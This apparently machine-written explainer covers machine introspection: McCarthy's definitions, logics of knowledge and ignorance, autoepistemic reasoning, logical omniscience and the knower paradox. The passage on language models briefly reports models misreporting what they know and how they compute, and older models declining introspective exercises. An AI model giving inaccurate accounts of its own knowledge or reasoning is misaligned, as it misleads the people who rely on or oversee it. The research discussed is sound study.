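# Machine introspection: how a system can represent and justify its own knowledge for others to inspect

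## What would it mean for a machine to know what it knows?

Machine introspection is the ability of a computer system to form beliefs or give reports about its own states: what information it has, what it lacks, and how it reached a conclusion. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1970s, first with programs that store their beliefs as sentences of logic and more recently with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program that can establish that it lacks a fact can look for it instead of guessing, and a person deciding whether to rely on a program's answer would like to see what it is based on.

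The term "introspection" comes from the study of human minds, where its meaning is still disputed. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) recounts that some philosophers and psychologists tie introspection closely to consciousness, while others think it is an elaborate illusion. Most work on machines sets consciousness aside and addresses the narrower question of what information a system has about itself and what it can do with that information. Researchers can study this without deciding whether the system experiences anything.

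### Holding, representing and justifying

A simple program can store the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia in a table with a column of countries and a column of capitals. When someone types "Australia", the program finds the row and prints "Canberra". It holds the information in the sense that the information is in its memory and determines what it prints. But the table contains nothing about the program itself, so it has no row that answers "Do you know the capital of Australia?"

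Now suppose a programmer adds a routine that checks whether the table has a row for a given country and stores the result as an entry, such as "I have a capital for Australia" or "I have no capital for Mongolia". These entries are second-order representations because they represent the program's other representations. The program can now report whether it knows a country's capital, and it can prompt its user for the capital of Mongolia. It still cannot explain to a user why it gives Canberra and not Sydney.

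That requires the program to have grounds for its answers. It might record, next to its entry for Australia, that it derived the entry from two others: that Australia's national government sits in Canberra, and that a country's capital is the city where its national government sits. A reader who sees this record, and not just the answer, can notice that the rule is unreliable. It gives the right capital for Australia but the wrong one for the Netherlands, whose government sits in The Hague and whose capital is Amsterdam.

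A program can record the grounds for its conclusions without having any entries about itself. Many programs can print a trace of the steps by which they reached a result, and the trace need not contain a statement such as "I believe that Canberra is the capital". *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, by Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, makes much the same distinction, following a meeting that the US defence research agency held in April 2004. It defines self-explanation as the ability to recount and justify one's actions and inferences, which does not presuppose a full model of oneself. It distinguishes this from explicit self-awareness, in which a system has a model of its own knowledge, goals and abilities that it can reason with and communicate. It also distinguishes it from self-monitoring, in which a system watches and adjusts its internal processes without necessarily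 reasoning about them, as an operating system does when it keeps track of free memory.

Amir and colleagues describe KRAKEN, a system whose early versions had problems because they lacked second-order representation. The company Cycorp built KRAKEN to ask people questions and add their answers to a large store of common-sense facts. The early versions held plenty of information but did not represent their own goals or their reasons for asking a question. They therefore could not judge whether a question was worth asking, phrase it in light of the earlier conversation, or detect that they were annoying the user. Cycorp addressed this by having KRAKEN keep a formal record of the whole conversation, which it could then reason about like any other subject.

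If someone had entered "Sydney" in the table by mistake, the program would hold a false belief about Australia, but its entry "I have Sydney as the capital of Australia" would be a true belief about the program. Self-knowledge here means a true belief about one's own state that depends on that state in the right way, so a system can have it however wrong it is about the world. Having good grounds for a claim about Australia also differs from having access to one's own beliefs, a distinction philosophers have examined at length in humans.

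A program that correctly prints "Canberra" a thousand times has shown that it holds the fact, but the repetition adds no evidence that it represents its own knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that good performance on a task cannot by itself establish introspection. It sets a formal requirement for experiments on language models: the test must be one where a system that represents its own states would behave differently from a system that merely has them.

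### McCarthy's definitions

Later researchers most often start from the definition given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. To answer the objection that machines have no beliefs, McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. Often a running program's state cannot be observed directly, or would take far too long to simulate in full, and a statement about what the program believes is the most compact description available. By this standard even a thermostat has beliefs, such as the belief that the room is too cold. Few useful machines in 1979 had beliefs about beliefs, but McCarthy thought programs would need them to reason about what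 knowledge they lack and where to get it.

For McCarthy, a machine introspects when it "comes to have beliefs about its own mental state". The simplest case is a program that determines whether it has a certain piece of information and, if not, asks for it, as the capitals program does with its added routine. Another example is an operating system that every few minutes computes a checksum of itself, a number derived from its own code, to check that no fault has altered it. McCarthy also distinguished believing a rule from using it. Many programs of the time could apply *modus ponens*, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". To believe that the step is valid, a program would need a language that can express sentences about sentences.

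McCarthy expected introspection to be easier for programs than for people, since a program can inspect all the memory that holds its data and instructions. A program with enough storage could even simulate itself to predict its own reaction to an input, but if the prediction were faster than the reaction, the program could refuse to do what it had predicted. McCarthy concluded that self-simulation must be slow, which did not trouble him. The obstacle in 1979 was that programmers did not yet know how to make a program inspect itself usefully.

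McCarthy's later work shifted the emphasis from a system's beliefs about itself to its ability to observe itself. *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy 1995) treats a program's consciousness of self as its having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. The version that McCarthy revised until 2002 describes introspective knowledge more specifically, as the further knowledge a system gains by observing some of the information it contains. This knowledge must also cover ignorance, because a robot will often have to conclude that the information in its memory does not decide a question and that it must look outside. The capitals program may have no entry for Australia and yet hold the seat of government and the rule from which the answer follows, so a failed search for the entry does not prove that the program lacks the answer. It has to establish that nothing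 in its memory implies one, and researchers have devised logical languages for statements of this kind.

Both definitions are broad, especially the earlier one. Forming any belief about one's own state satisfies it, whether or not the belief is true and however it arose. Current researchers tend to require more. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves "introspection" for reports that match how the system actually behaves on a task and arise from the process they describe.

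### Two kinds of system

McCarthy had in mind programs that store their beliefs as sentences in a knowledge base. The sentences are written in a representation language, a notation with fixed rules of meaning, usually some form of mathematical logic. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, gives the example of a driver who sees a sign that bars vehicles higher than two metres from a tunnel. A program in the driver's place might store the sentence height(truck) = 3 and another stating that for every x, if height(x) > 2, then x cannot pass through the tunnel. From these and a little arithmetic, it can mechanically derive that the truck cannot pass, and begin to plan another route. The capital of Australia would be one more sentence, such as capital(Australia, Canberra). Anyone who has learned the notation can read that sentence, or delete it and see which conclusions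 the program can no longer derive.

Sentences about the program itself can go into the same store. Bolander lists some that an introspective program might contain, such as "I have no knowledge about a striped block" and "I believe that some of my beliefs are false". Such systems have existed for decades. CASSIE, developed at the State University of New York at Buffalo, has a term in its logic that stands for itself and can refer to its own beliefs and report in English on its past actions.

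A language model is built differently. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. The result depends on the weights, billions of stored numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts during training until the model's predictions fit a vast collection of text. The operations are arranged in layers, often several dozen, and each layer works on numbers produced by earlier layers. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the long lists of numbers into which a model turns words before it produces words again. In ordinary use, the activations change with every word, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. After initial training, developers refine the model with techniques that the *International AI Safety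 Report 2026* calls post-training. Much of a chatbot's manner, including how it talks about itself, comes from this stage.

A model that continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" holds that information, as the two-column table does, but no line in its weights reads capital(Australia, Canberra). The knowledge is spread across many weights, each of which also affects many other predictions. McCarthy's point about open memory still literally applies, since engineers can copy out every weight and activation, but the copy does little to help a reader. McCarthy (2004) wrote more generally in *Notes on Self-Awareness* that what a person or a robot knows about its situation cannot be expressed in terms of its neural states or the basic states of its machinery.

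A self-report is any statement that a system makes about its own knowledge, reasoning or internal state. Chatbots produce self-reports on request, but these may be confabulations, which are plausible self-reports that do not derive from the state or process they describe. Models can easily confabulate because their training texts are full of people describing their own thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they do not have, disclaim knowledge they do have, or misdescribe how they carry out a calculation. Some older versions of Anthropic's Claude were also reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and variants that the company had trained to avoid refusals did better, so a poor self-report can reflect how post-training taught a model to respond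 more than a missing ability.

The difference between having a state and representing it is also harder to pin down in a language model. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who stimulates part of a model to make it more likely to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model naturally begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The answer is accurate and depends on the state it describes, but the model may have had no representation of that state before it produced the last word. Lindsey therefore requires that an introspective report derive from an internal representation of the state, formed before or while the model gives the report. He concedes that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of such a representation.

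### What inspection by others requires

A machine could satisfy McCarthy's definition without anybody else being able to tell. Other people can inspect what a machine knows about itself only if they share a language with it. To explain why, McCarthy pictured memory as a huge network in which a thought is a temporary node that gets its meaning from its links to other nodes, which get theirs in the same way. Transmitting the full thought would require transmitting all of the network that can be reached from it, which is ordinarily its owner's entire experience, and the programs that act on that network. Even then, the recipient would have to find equivalents in a different network. Thoughts therefore need to be translated into a public language. McCarthy held that this translation is always approximate and that some things, such as the information people use to recognise a face, hardly translate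 at all.

Designers of knowledge bases narrow the gap between a system's internal knowledge and its reports by choosing an internal language that people can also read. McCarthy wanted a single formalism for a system's facts about itself, to serve "both as an internal language for the system" and as an external language for people and other systems. Language models report in English, but their internal states are not in a language that anyone reads.

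A shared language makes a statement intelligible, but the statement must also depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different statement. Lindsey calls this dependence grounding, and a statement can be accurate without it. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, because its developers trained it to produce that description. It would still produce the same description if someone could replace its architecture with a different one.

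A knowledge base, too, can report that it knows something without checking. A programmer can write a line of code that prints "I know the capital of Australia" whatever the table contains, and the message will be true only while the entry is there. A stored sentence can also have no effect on what the program does, if the parts that choose its actions never consult it. A machine can have beliefs about how reliably its beliefs about itself match its actual state. McCarthy wrote out in logic the case of a machine that knows it will be aware of a low battery whenever the battery is low, and the case of a machine that knows it may not be, perhaps because a sensor is broken. The second machine is worse informed about its battery, but it can warn its users that the battery may be low even when it reports nothing.

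The inspector still has to check the link between what a system reports and what it holds. With a knowledge base, the inspector can remove the entry for Australia, ask the question again, and see whether the program still reports that it has an answer. The canned message fails this test because it doesn't change. Researchers can try something similar with a language model by altering its activations and checking whether its reports change to match, but they must first work out what each pattern of activations represents. When a second system translates activations into words, Anthropic checks the description by training another model to reconstruct the original activations from it alone. The reasoning is that if the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured something about the activations. Such descriptions still sometimes contain invented details.

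Comparing a report with the system's behaviour is easier and catches false reports, but it is weaker evidence that a true report came from introspection. A model that has just given a string of strange answers can reread them and conclude that someone has tampered with its instructions. The conclusion may well be correct, but any outside reader of the conversation could have drawn it. Most of the effort has gone into ruling out explanations of this sort. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of experiments with altered activations and found the results "fairly messy", with other factors able to account for much of what had looked like introspection.

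## How can a program state what it knows and does not know?

A program that stores its beliefs as sentences can describe those beliefs in the same notation, if the notation can refer to them. Researchers worked out much of the logic for this in the 1980s and 1990s. They had little trouble with sentences beginning "I know that", but found it much harder to give a program a sound way of concluding "I do not know whether".

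### What a robot needs to state about itself

McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, described a robot that stores all its knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic. A sentence affects the robot's reasoning only once it enters a particular part of memory, which McCarthy called its consciousness. Some sentences enter automatically, such as one recording who has just come into the room. Others enter because the robot examines its own memory, and McCarthy listed what it should be able to observe.

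The robot should keep a journal of events and of its own thinking so that it can refer to what it believed or did earlier. It should be able to form sentences about its goals and intentions, and to work out which goals it can currently achieve. It should also observe how it arrived at its beliefs, since most of them come from uncertain reasoning and may need revision, and it should be able to answer the question "Why don't I believe P?" In *Todd Moody's Zombies* (1997), McCarthy added that a stack of subgoals, the list of pending tasks that many programs work through, is not enough unless it is "observable and not merely obeyable". A program can carry out the tasks on such a list without containing any sentences about the list. He made the same criticism of programs that record the reasons for their beliefs but cannot form sentences about those records.

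Another item on the list is whether the robot knows a certain person's telephone number. If the number is in memory, or the robot has a procedure for getting it, the robot can usually establish by ordinary deduction that it knows the number. Ignorance is harder to establish, since the robot, like the capitals program, has to show that nothing in its memory implies the answer. McCarthy also used the question of whether the President is sitting or standing at this moment. Most people can reply at once that they do not know, and that thinking harder would not help. A robot that could not reach this conclusion might keep searching its memory for ever.

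Proving that it does not know something is difficult for a program, partly for a logical reason. Every sentence follows from contradictory premises, so a robot that proves that some sentence does not follow from its beliefs has also proved that its beliefs are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy borrowed a workaround from Gödel's later work on set theory, in which the robot proves only that if its beliefs are consistent, the sentence does not follow.

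The following argument could show that a robot cannot tell from memory whether the President is sitting or standing. If the robot's beliefs are consistent, there is some possible situation in which all of them are true. Suppose the President is standing in that situation. If every stored belief would still be true with the President sitting, the robot's memory is compatible with either posture, and the robot will have to turn on a television or ask someone.

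### An operator for "it is known that"

To state such a conclusion, the robot needs a symbol for knowledge. Bolander introduces one with a robot that has to rearrange blocks. A black block and a white block stand on the floor, and a dotted block is on top of the black one. The robot's knowledge base contains three sentences:

KOn(black, floor)
KOn(dotted, black)
KOn(white, floor)

The symbol K means "it is known that". A second symbol, B, means "it is believed that" and lets a program keep beliefs that may be false in the same store as known facts, but marked as separate from them.

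Someone now adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The knowledge base has not changed, so it contains nothing about a striped block. The sensible response is to ask the user where the block is, and for that the robot has to register its own ignorance. Using ¬ for "not", it can put one K inside another:

K¬KOn(striped, white)

This means that the robot knows that it does not know the striped block to be on the white one. The order of the symbols matters. K¬On(striped, white) would mean that the robot knows the striped block is *not* on the white one, which is information about the block and would be some help in finding it. To state that it does not know *whether* the striped block is on the floor, the robot must deny both kinds of knowledge (∧ means "and"):

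K(¬KOn(striped, floor) ∧ ¬K¬On(striped, floor))

Bolander generalises this into a sentence meaning that for every x, the robot does not know whether x is on the striped block or whether the striped block is on x. Such a sentence is easy to get slightly wrong. Elsewhere he gives the robot the general law that if one thing is on another, the second is not on the first. This law implies that nothing is on itself, so a robot that holds it knows that the striped block is not on itself, which makes the sentence false.

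K can be treated grammatically as an operator or a predicate. An operator attaches to a complete sentence, as "not" does. A predicate applies to the name of a sentence, so the robot can generalise over sentences and state that it knows nothing about a striped block. Bolander prefers predicates for this reason, although the added expressiveness also allows paradoxes of self-reference. The logics in the rest of this section use operators.

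The operator K usually gets its meaning from possible worlds. For any sentence φ, Kφ is true when φ is true in every world that the robot cannot rule out. If the dotted block hides the white one from its camera, the robot cannot rule out a world with a white block on the floor or a world without one, so it does not know that the white block is there. It still knows that the dotted block is on the black one, because that is true in all the remaining worlds.

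Logicians usually add two principles about a system's knowledge of its own knowledge:

Positive introspection: Kφ → KKφ
Negative introspection: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ

The arrow means "if... then". Under the first principle, a system that knows something also knows that it knows it. The second is much more demanding because it requires the system to be aware of every gap in its knowledge, including gaps about things it has never considered.

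Even with both principles, the robot cannot deduce its ignorance of the striped block from the three sentences it started with. Those sentences record three things it knows, but they don't rule out its knowing a fourth. If the robot doesn't know something, negative introspection implies that it knows it doesn't know. To establish that it doesn't know, the robot needs a further premise, that its knowledge base contains everything it knows.

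### Drawing conclusions from ignorance

Robert Moore, a researcher at SRI International, built this premise into the definition of a belief set. In *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1983), he modeled how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs, and called the model autoepistemic logic. The logic is nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can make the agent withdraw a conclusion. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

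The logic writes Lφ for "I believe that φ". A set of beliefs is stable if it contains all its own logical consequences and matches its own description of itself: whenever φ is in the set, Lφ is in it, and whenever φ is not in the set, ¬Lφ is. Konolige, who also worked at SRI, points out that stability is not enough to make beliefs reasonable. From the premise "p or q", an agent could adopt p for no reason, add Lp, and still have a stable set. Moore therefore required every belief to follow from the agent's premises together with the facts about what it does and does not believe. A set T that meets this requirement is a stable expansion of the premises A:

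T = Cn(A ∪ {Lφ : φ ∈ T} ∪ {¬Lφ : φ ∉ T})

Cn means all the logical consequences of what is in the brackets, ∪ joins sets, and ∈ and ∉ mean "is in" and "is not in". Because T appears on both sides of the equation, one cannot calculate it directly. One proposes a candidate T, adds Lφ to the premises for every φ in T and ¬Lφ for every φ outside it, and derives all that follows. If the result is exactly T, the candidate satisfies the equation.

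Suppose the only premise is that the President is sitting or standing. A candidate that includes "The President is sitting" fails. Adding L(sitting) does not help, because an agent's believing something does not imply that it is true. The candidate that passes contains "sitting or standing" but neither alternative alone, so it also contains ¬L(sitting) and ¬L(standing). The agent believes that it has no belief about which posture is right, as McCarthy wanted.

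Ignorance can also tell an agent something about the world. Someone who is asked whether they have an older brother usually says no without having any record of the brother's non-existence. They reason that if they had one, they would know. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in teaching slides on knowledge representation, file this under "familiarity", together with very unusual events. Let b stand for "I have an older brother". The agent has one premise:

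b → Lb

If b were in T, something would have to imply it. The premise does not, because b is its antecedent, and Lb does not either. So b is not in T, and the definition adds ¬Lb. Together, ¬Lb and the premise imply ¬b, which means the agent has no older brother. If its parents later tell it that it has one, b becomes a premise, ¬Lb is removed, and ¬b no longer follows.

The conclusion is more secure than a guess because, if the agent does not believe that it has a brother, the conclusion can be wrong only if the premise is false. Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, wanted programs to state such premises in full. In *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, Schubert (2005) imagines a household robot whose owner comes home and asks whether anyone phoned. A robot that answered "no" whenever it could not derive "yes" could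 be wrong if it had been out of earshot. Schubert's robot reasons that it hears the phone if it is awake and near enough, that it remembers such events for at least several days, that its records show it was awake and nearby all afternoon, and that it remembers no call. If its answer is wrong, the owner can check these premises to find the false one.

### Beliefs that support themselves

Moore's definition allows some beliefs that it should not. Suppose an agent's only premise is Lp → p, which means "if I believe p, then p is true". Two sets of beliefs satisfy the definition. The first omits p and contains ¬Lp, and nothing in it implies p. The second contains p, so the definition adds Lp, which together with the premise implies p. In this second set, the agent believes p only because it believes p. If p is "there is a striped block behind the door", the agent may believe in the block without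 having had any evidence for it.

The trouble comes from the set {Lφ : φ ∈ T}, which allows the agent to assume that it has a belief before it has derived it. Konolige removes this set and keeps the negative one. In his version, which he calls ideally grounded, an agent may start by assuming that it lacks certain beliefs, but it has to earn each positive one. It must first derive φ, and only then may it add Lφ. With the premise Lp → p, the agent would need Lp to derive p and would need p to derive Lp. It can get neither, so only the expansion without p survives. (Groundedness in this sense is about whether premises support a belief. It is a different matter from the grounding of self-reports.)

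Konolige had to treat the two kinds of assumption differently because an agent cannot derive ¬Lp ("I do not believe p") the way it derives Lp ("I believe p"). A rule for concluding ¬Lp would have to account for every possible derivation of p, including those that use the rule's own conclusion. So the agent assumes at the start what it will not believe, derives everything it can, and checks at the end that the assumptions still hold.

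Konolige had earlier proposed two other conditions. The moderate one accepts an expansion only if it is minimal, meaning that no stable set containing the same premises has a smaller set of beliefs about the outside world. This also excludes the self-supporting p, since the set without it is stable and contains less. The strong condition also blocks certain inferences according to how the premises are written. *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics* cites this dependence on syntax in explaining why the condition did not give a satisfactory account of how Moore's logic relates to other logics of default reasoning. In its weakest form, Konolige's ideal version also has this problem to some extent. From Lp → p and ¬Lp → p, an agent can conclude p, because p follows whether or not the agent believes it. Replacing the first premise with L(p ∧ p) → p should make no difference,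 but it leaves no acceptable belief set. Adding the standard principles for L fixes this and makes the ideal version coincide with the moderate one. Konolige recommends this combination for an ideal agent.

Konolige accepts that Lp → p, "if the agent believes p, then p is true", can be a reasonable premise. It is not a truth of logic, because an agent can believe false things, but it may be a correct claim about how reliable the agent's belief is on a particular subject. In his example, an agent believes that the office copier is broken, and that if it doesn't know the repairman has arrived, the copier must be working. Together these premises imply that the agent believes the repairman has arrived. But they don't imply that he *has* arrived, so they have no expansion under either Moore's definition or Konolige's. With the extra premise "if I believe the repairman has arrived, then he has",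 the agent concludes that he is there. The argument is not circular, because the belief in his arrival came from the other two premises, though a cautious designer might prefer the agent to doubt one of them.

### Only knowing

Moore put the assumption that the agent has no other beliefs into the definition of T, outside the language in which the agent reasons, so the agent cannot state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* lists, among the early systems of this kind, one that the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque published in 1990. It has an operator O, and Oφ means "φ is all that I know".

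His definition uses possible worlds. Kφ is true when φ holds in every world that the agent considers possible. Oφ is true when, in addition, the agent considers possible every world in which φ holds, so φ is all the agent knows about the world. Let φ be the conjunction of Bolander's three facts about the blocks. All three facts hold in some worlds where the striped block is on the white one and in others where it is on the floor. If Oφ is true, the robot considers all of these worlds possible, so ¬KOn(striped, white) follows, which it did not from the three K sentences alone.

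When φ mentions knowledge, the definition checks it against the same set of worlds. O(b → Kb) implies K¬b, so the agent again concludes that it has no older brother. Levesque proved that the belief sets that satisfy Oφ are exactly Moore's stable expansions of φ, so only knowing has the same weakness. For example, O(Kp → p) is true both of an agent that considers all worlds possible and of one that considers only the p-worlds possible. An agent can therefore state everything in its knowledge base and still leave open whether it believes p.

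Levesque also proposed describing a knowledge base by what people can do with it rather than by how it stores sentences. They can TELL it a sentence, which removes the worlds in which that sentence is false, or ASK it whether a sentence is true. Both operations accept sentences containing K, so a user can ask about the world and about the knowledge base in the same language. Suppose someone tells the robot that there is a block on the white one but not which block. It should answer yes to K∃xOn(x, white), "Do you know that something is on the white block?", and no to ∃xKOn(x, white), "Is there something that you know to be on the white block?" The symbol ∃x means "there is an x such that", and its position relative to K distinguishes knowing that something is there from knowing which thing it is. From these two answers, the robot can work out that it should ask the user which block is on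 the white one.

The second formula needs care, as Schubert shows with telephone numbers. A program might store the fact that Bill's number is the easiest number to remember without knowing what that number is. In an ordinary logic, this fact is enough to prove that there is some x that the program knows to be Bill's number. To prevent this, Schubert lets x stand only for actual strings of digits, so the program can claim to know the number only if it could dial it.

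### Logical omniscience

In a possible-worlds logic, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. If φ is true in all the worlds it considers possible and φ implies ψ, then ψ is true in all of them too. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and no person or program has it. Konolige used chess as an example. A beginner who has just learned the rules is asked whether White can force a win, and she says that she does not know. But the rules determine the answer, so according to the logic she has known it since she learned them, and her statement about her own knowledge is false.

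One reply is that the logic describes implicit knowledge, whereas when people talk about knowledge they usually mean the explicit kind. In Bolander's definition, a system explicitly knows the sentences stored in its knowledge base as premises, and implicitly knows whatever else its rules could derive from them. The block-moving robot explicitly knows that the dotted block is on the black one. If it also has the law that two things cannot each be on top of the other, it implicitly knows that the black block is not on the dotted one. The beginner's knowledge of who wins at chess would be implicit in the same way. Bolander accepts omniscience in this implicit sense because he wants to guarantee that a system can never derive a contradiction, so everything it could derive matters.

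Users want a self-report to tell them what the system can work out in a reasonable time, and neither reading of K quite fits this. If K means implicit knowledge, a chess program that reports "I do not know whether White can force a win" is mistaken, because the rules of chess determine the answer, yet this is the report a user would want. If K means explicit knowledge, the robot should report that it does not know whether the black block is on the dotted one, even though it could quickly deduce the answer.

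Schubert adopts a standard of this sort from earlier work with Aaron Kaplan. Their model also has operations called TELL and ASK, but here ASK is an actual retrieval procedure that must finish within reasonable limits. A system believes φ if ASK returns yes for it. Retrieval may involve a lot of computation. For example, few people have ever stored the sentence that Copenhagen is north of Rome, yet most would say that they already believed it. By contrast, people have to stop and work out whether 4567 is prime. To introspect, the system runs ASK on φ and reports "I know that φ" if the answer is yes and "I don't know that φ" if it is no. The second report can be true even when φ follows from the system's beliefs, and it may become false once the system has done the calculation.

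Another approach builds into the logic the fact that time passes while a reasoner reasons. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* takes this approach and describes a program that solves Moore's brother problem in real time, with special treatment of "now". Konolige (1985), in *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection*, wanted a theory of a robot's knowledge of its own beliefs that could both describe introspection as it actually occurs and provide an effective way of adding it to robots. A model of an ideal agent does not meet the first aim, because real agents run out of time.

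### The assumption of perfect access

Besides having no limits on its reasoning, Moore's agent differs from a real program in that it cannot be wrong about what it believes, though it may be wrong about the President, the copier or its family. By definition, a stable expansion T contains Lφ whenever it contains φ, and ¬Lφ whenever it does not contain φ. Konolige describes the logic as characterising agents with "complete introspective access to their own beliefs". The logic does not represent the process by which an agent finds out what is in T, so it cannot represent errors in that process.

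Konolige considered adding the principle that an agent that believes φ does not believe ¬φ, but found that it did not change the belief sets in his grounded systems. He concluded, in effect, that even an agent with perfect access to its own beliefs cannot detect that they are incoherent by reasoning about them.

A program can use a lookup routine to establish reliably that a sentence is in its memory. It cannot always establish that a sentence does not follow from what is in memory, because no algorithm for the full logic of "all" and "some" can decide in every case whether one sentence follows from others. The program therefore has to stop searching for a proof at some point and take its failure to find one as a sign that none exists. As a result, it can report that it does not know something its beliefs imply.

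The program must also keep its statements about itself up to date. Suppose the block-moving robot concludes that it does not know where the striped block is and stores K¬KOn(striped, floor). The user then tells it that the block is on the floor, and it stores KOn(striped, floor). In Moore's logic, adding this premise gives a new expansion without the old statement of ignorance, but the old sentence stays in the robot's memory until a routine deletes it. Without that routine, the robot can pick up the block from the floor and still report, when asked, that it does not know the block is there.

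## Can a system describe all of its own beliefs without contradiction?

A robot whose K is an operator has to report its beliefs one at a time. To state that some of its beliefs are false, or that another robot knows everything it knows, it needs K as a predicate, so that a variable can take the place of a sentence's name. Bolander gives an example with three programs that gather information online. One of them, Ole, learns that Bill has visited every site that Sue has, and concludes:

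∀x(K(Sue, x) → K(Bill, x))

Bill knows every sentence that Sue knows, so Ole can question Bill alone and send Sue off on another task.

But once sentences have names, a sentence can refer to itself by name or description. A program can then derive a contradiction, and since everything follows from a contradiction, its knowledge base becomes useless.

### The knower paradox

The simplest case involves a person whom Bolander calls Mr. X and the following sentence:

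S: Mr. X does not know sentence S.

Let S be the sentence "Mr. X does not know S." Suppose that Mr. X knows S. Nobody can know something false, so S is true. But then Mr. X does not know S, which contradicts the supposition. So Mr. X does not know S. Since this is what S means, S is true. Mr. X can therefore express this truth but never know it, although somebody else can know it without difficulty.

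So far the result is strange but consistent. The problem arises when Mr. X follows the argument himself, which he can do because it is short and requires no special information. He then knows its conclusion, S.

The logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox in 1960, and Montague published a simpler variant in 1963. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states the variant compactly. It uses a sentence δ that is equivalent to "the agent does not know δ", and makes two assumptions. One is that whatever the agent knows is true, so K(φ) → φ holds for every sentence φ. The other is that the agent knows whatever the system proves, so that after proving φ one may write down K(φ). The contradiction takes seven lines (↔ means "if and only if"):

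1. δ ↔ ¬K(δ), by the choice of δ.
2. K(δ) → δ, because whatever the agent knows is true.
3. K(δ) → ¬K(δ), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K(δ), from line 3, since a claim that implies its own denial is false.
5. δ, from lines 1 and 4.
6. K(δ), because line 5 completes a proof of δ.
7. K(δ) ∧ ¬K(δ), from lines 4 and 6.

The step to line 6 is legitimate only because lines 1 to 5 rest on no temporary supposition. The second assumption allows a move from φ to K(φ) only when the system has proved φ. Allowing that move for any sentence φ would make the agent omniscient.

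If K means "is true" instead of "the agent knows", δ becomes the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Alfred Tarski used that sentence to show that a language containing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) therefore calls the knower paradox the "Arithmetic Undefinability of Knowledge". It adds that Montague's variant is more general than Tarski's result, because any predicate that behaves like truth satisfies both assumptions above, but a predicate can satisfy them without behaving like truth.

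### Where the sentence comes from

Sentences like δ are hard to forbid because, by the diagonal lemma, any language that can express basic arithmetic already contains one.

The proof begins by giving every formula a number, its code, which serves as its name. Operations on formulas then become operations on numbers, which arithmetic can describe. The proof needs one such operation, d, which takes a formula with a variable x and replaces x with the formula's own code. If "x is even" has the code 52, d turns it into "52 is even".

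Now take any property γ that the language can express, such as "the agent does not know x". Let α(x) be the formula "the result of applying d to x has the property γ". This formula has a gap too, and a code, which we can call a. Fill the gap with a, and call the resulting sentence δ. It means that the result of applying d to a has the property γ. But applying d to a means filling the gap in α with α's own code, and the result of that is δ. So δ is true if and only if δ has the property γ, and arithmetic can prove this:

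δ ↔ γ(δ)

With "the agent does not know x" as γ, this is line 1 of the derivation. (Strictly, the δ in brackets is the code of the sentence, here and in K(δ).)

A designer can also produce such a sentence by accident. Bolander wants a robot to be able to state that it knows nothing about a striped block. He defines About(x, striped) to hold of every sentence x that contains the word "striped", and writes:

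∀x(About(x, striped) → ¬K(x))

The sentence itself contains the word "striped", so it also applies to itself. If the robot knows the sentence, then the sentence is true, which implies that the robot does not know it. Deriving this contradiction takes only some arithmetic and one use of the principle that what the robot knows is true. Bolander compares the sentence to the remark "I know only two things about Malaysia", which itself seems to be a third thing the speaker knows about Malaysia.

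### Montague, Thomason and perfect introspection

In the derivation, the agent knows everything that the system proves. One can replace this sweeping assumption with more modest principles and still get a contradiction. Bolander proves three theorems of this kind, all with a sentence such as δ and a weak form of arithmetic. Each theorem rules out any agent for which all the marked principles hold without restriction. (For Montague's theorem, read "knows" for "believes".)

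| Principle | Montague | Thomason | Perfect introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent believes is true | yes | | |
| The agent believes, of each sentence, that if it believes it, it is true | yes | yes | |
| The agent believes the theorems of basic arithmetic | yes | yes | yes |
| If the agent believes "if φ, then ψ" and φ, it believes ψ | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent never believes both φ and ¬φ | | yes | yes |
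| If the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ | | yes | yes |
| If the agent does not believe φ, it believes that it does not | | | yes |

Montague's theorem is about knowledge. Its proof uses the argument about δ twice, once to reason about the agent and once as reasoning that the agent itself carries out.

Richmond Thomason's 1980 theorem is about belief, so it requires only that the agent trust its beliefs, not that they be true. From that trust, arithmetic and the ability to draw consequences, the agent comes to believe δ and also to believe that it does not believe δ. By positive introspection, it believes that it does believe δ. Its beliefs about whether it believes δ are therefore contradictory, which the fifth principle excludes. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) draws the same lesson for predicates: "mere *belief* in soundness is already deadly", even if the agent's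 beliefs are not sound.

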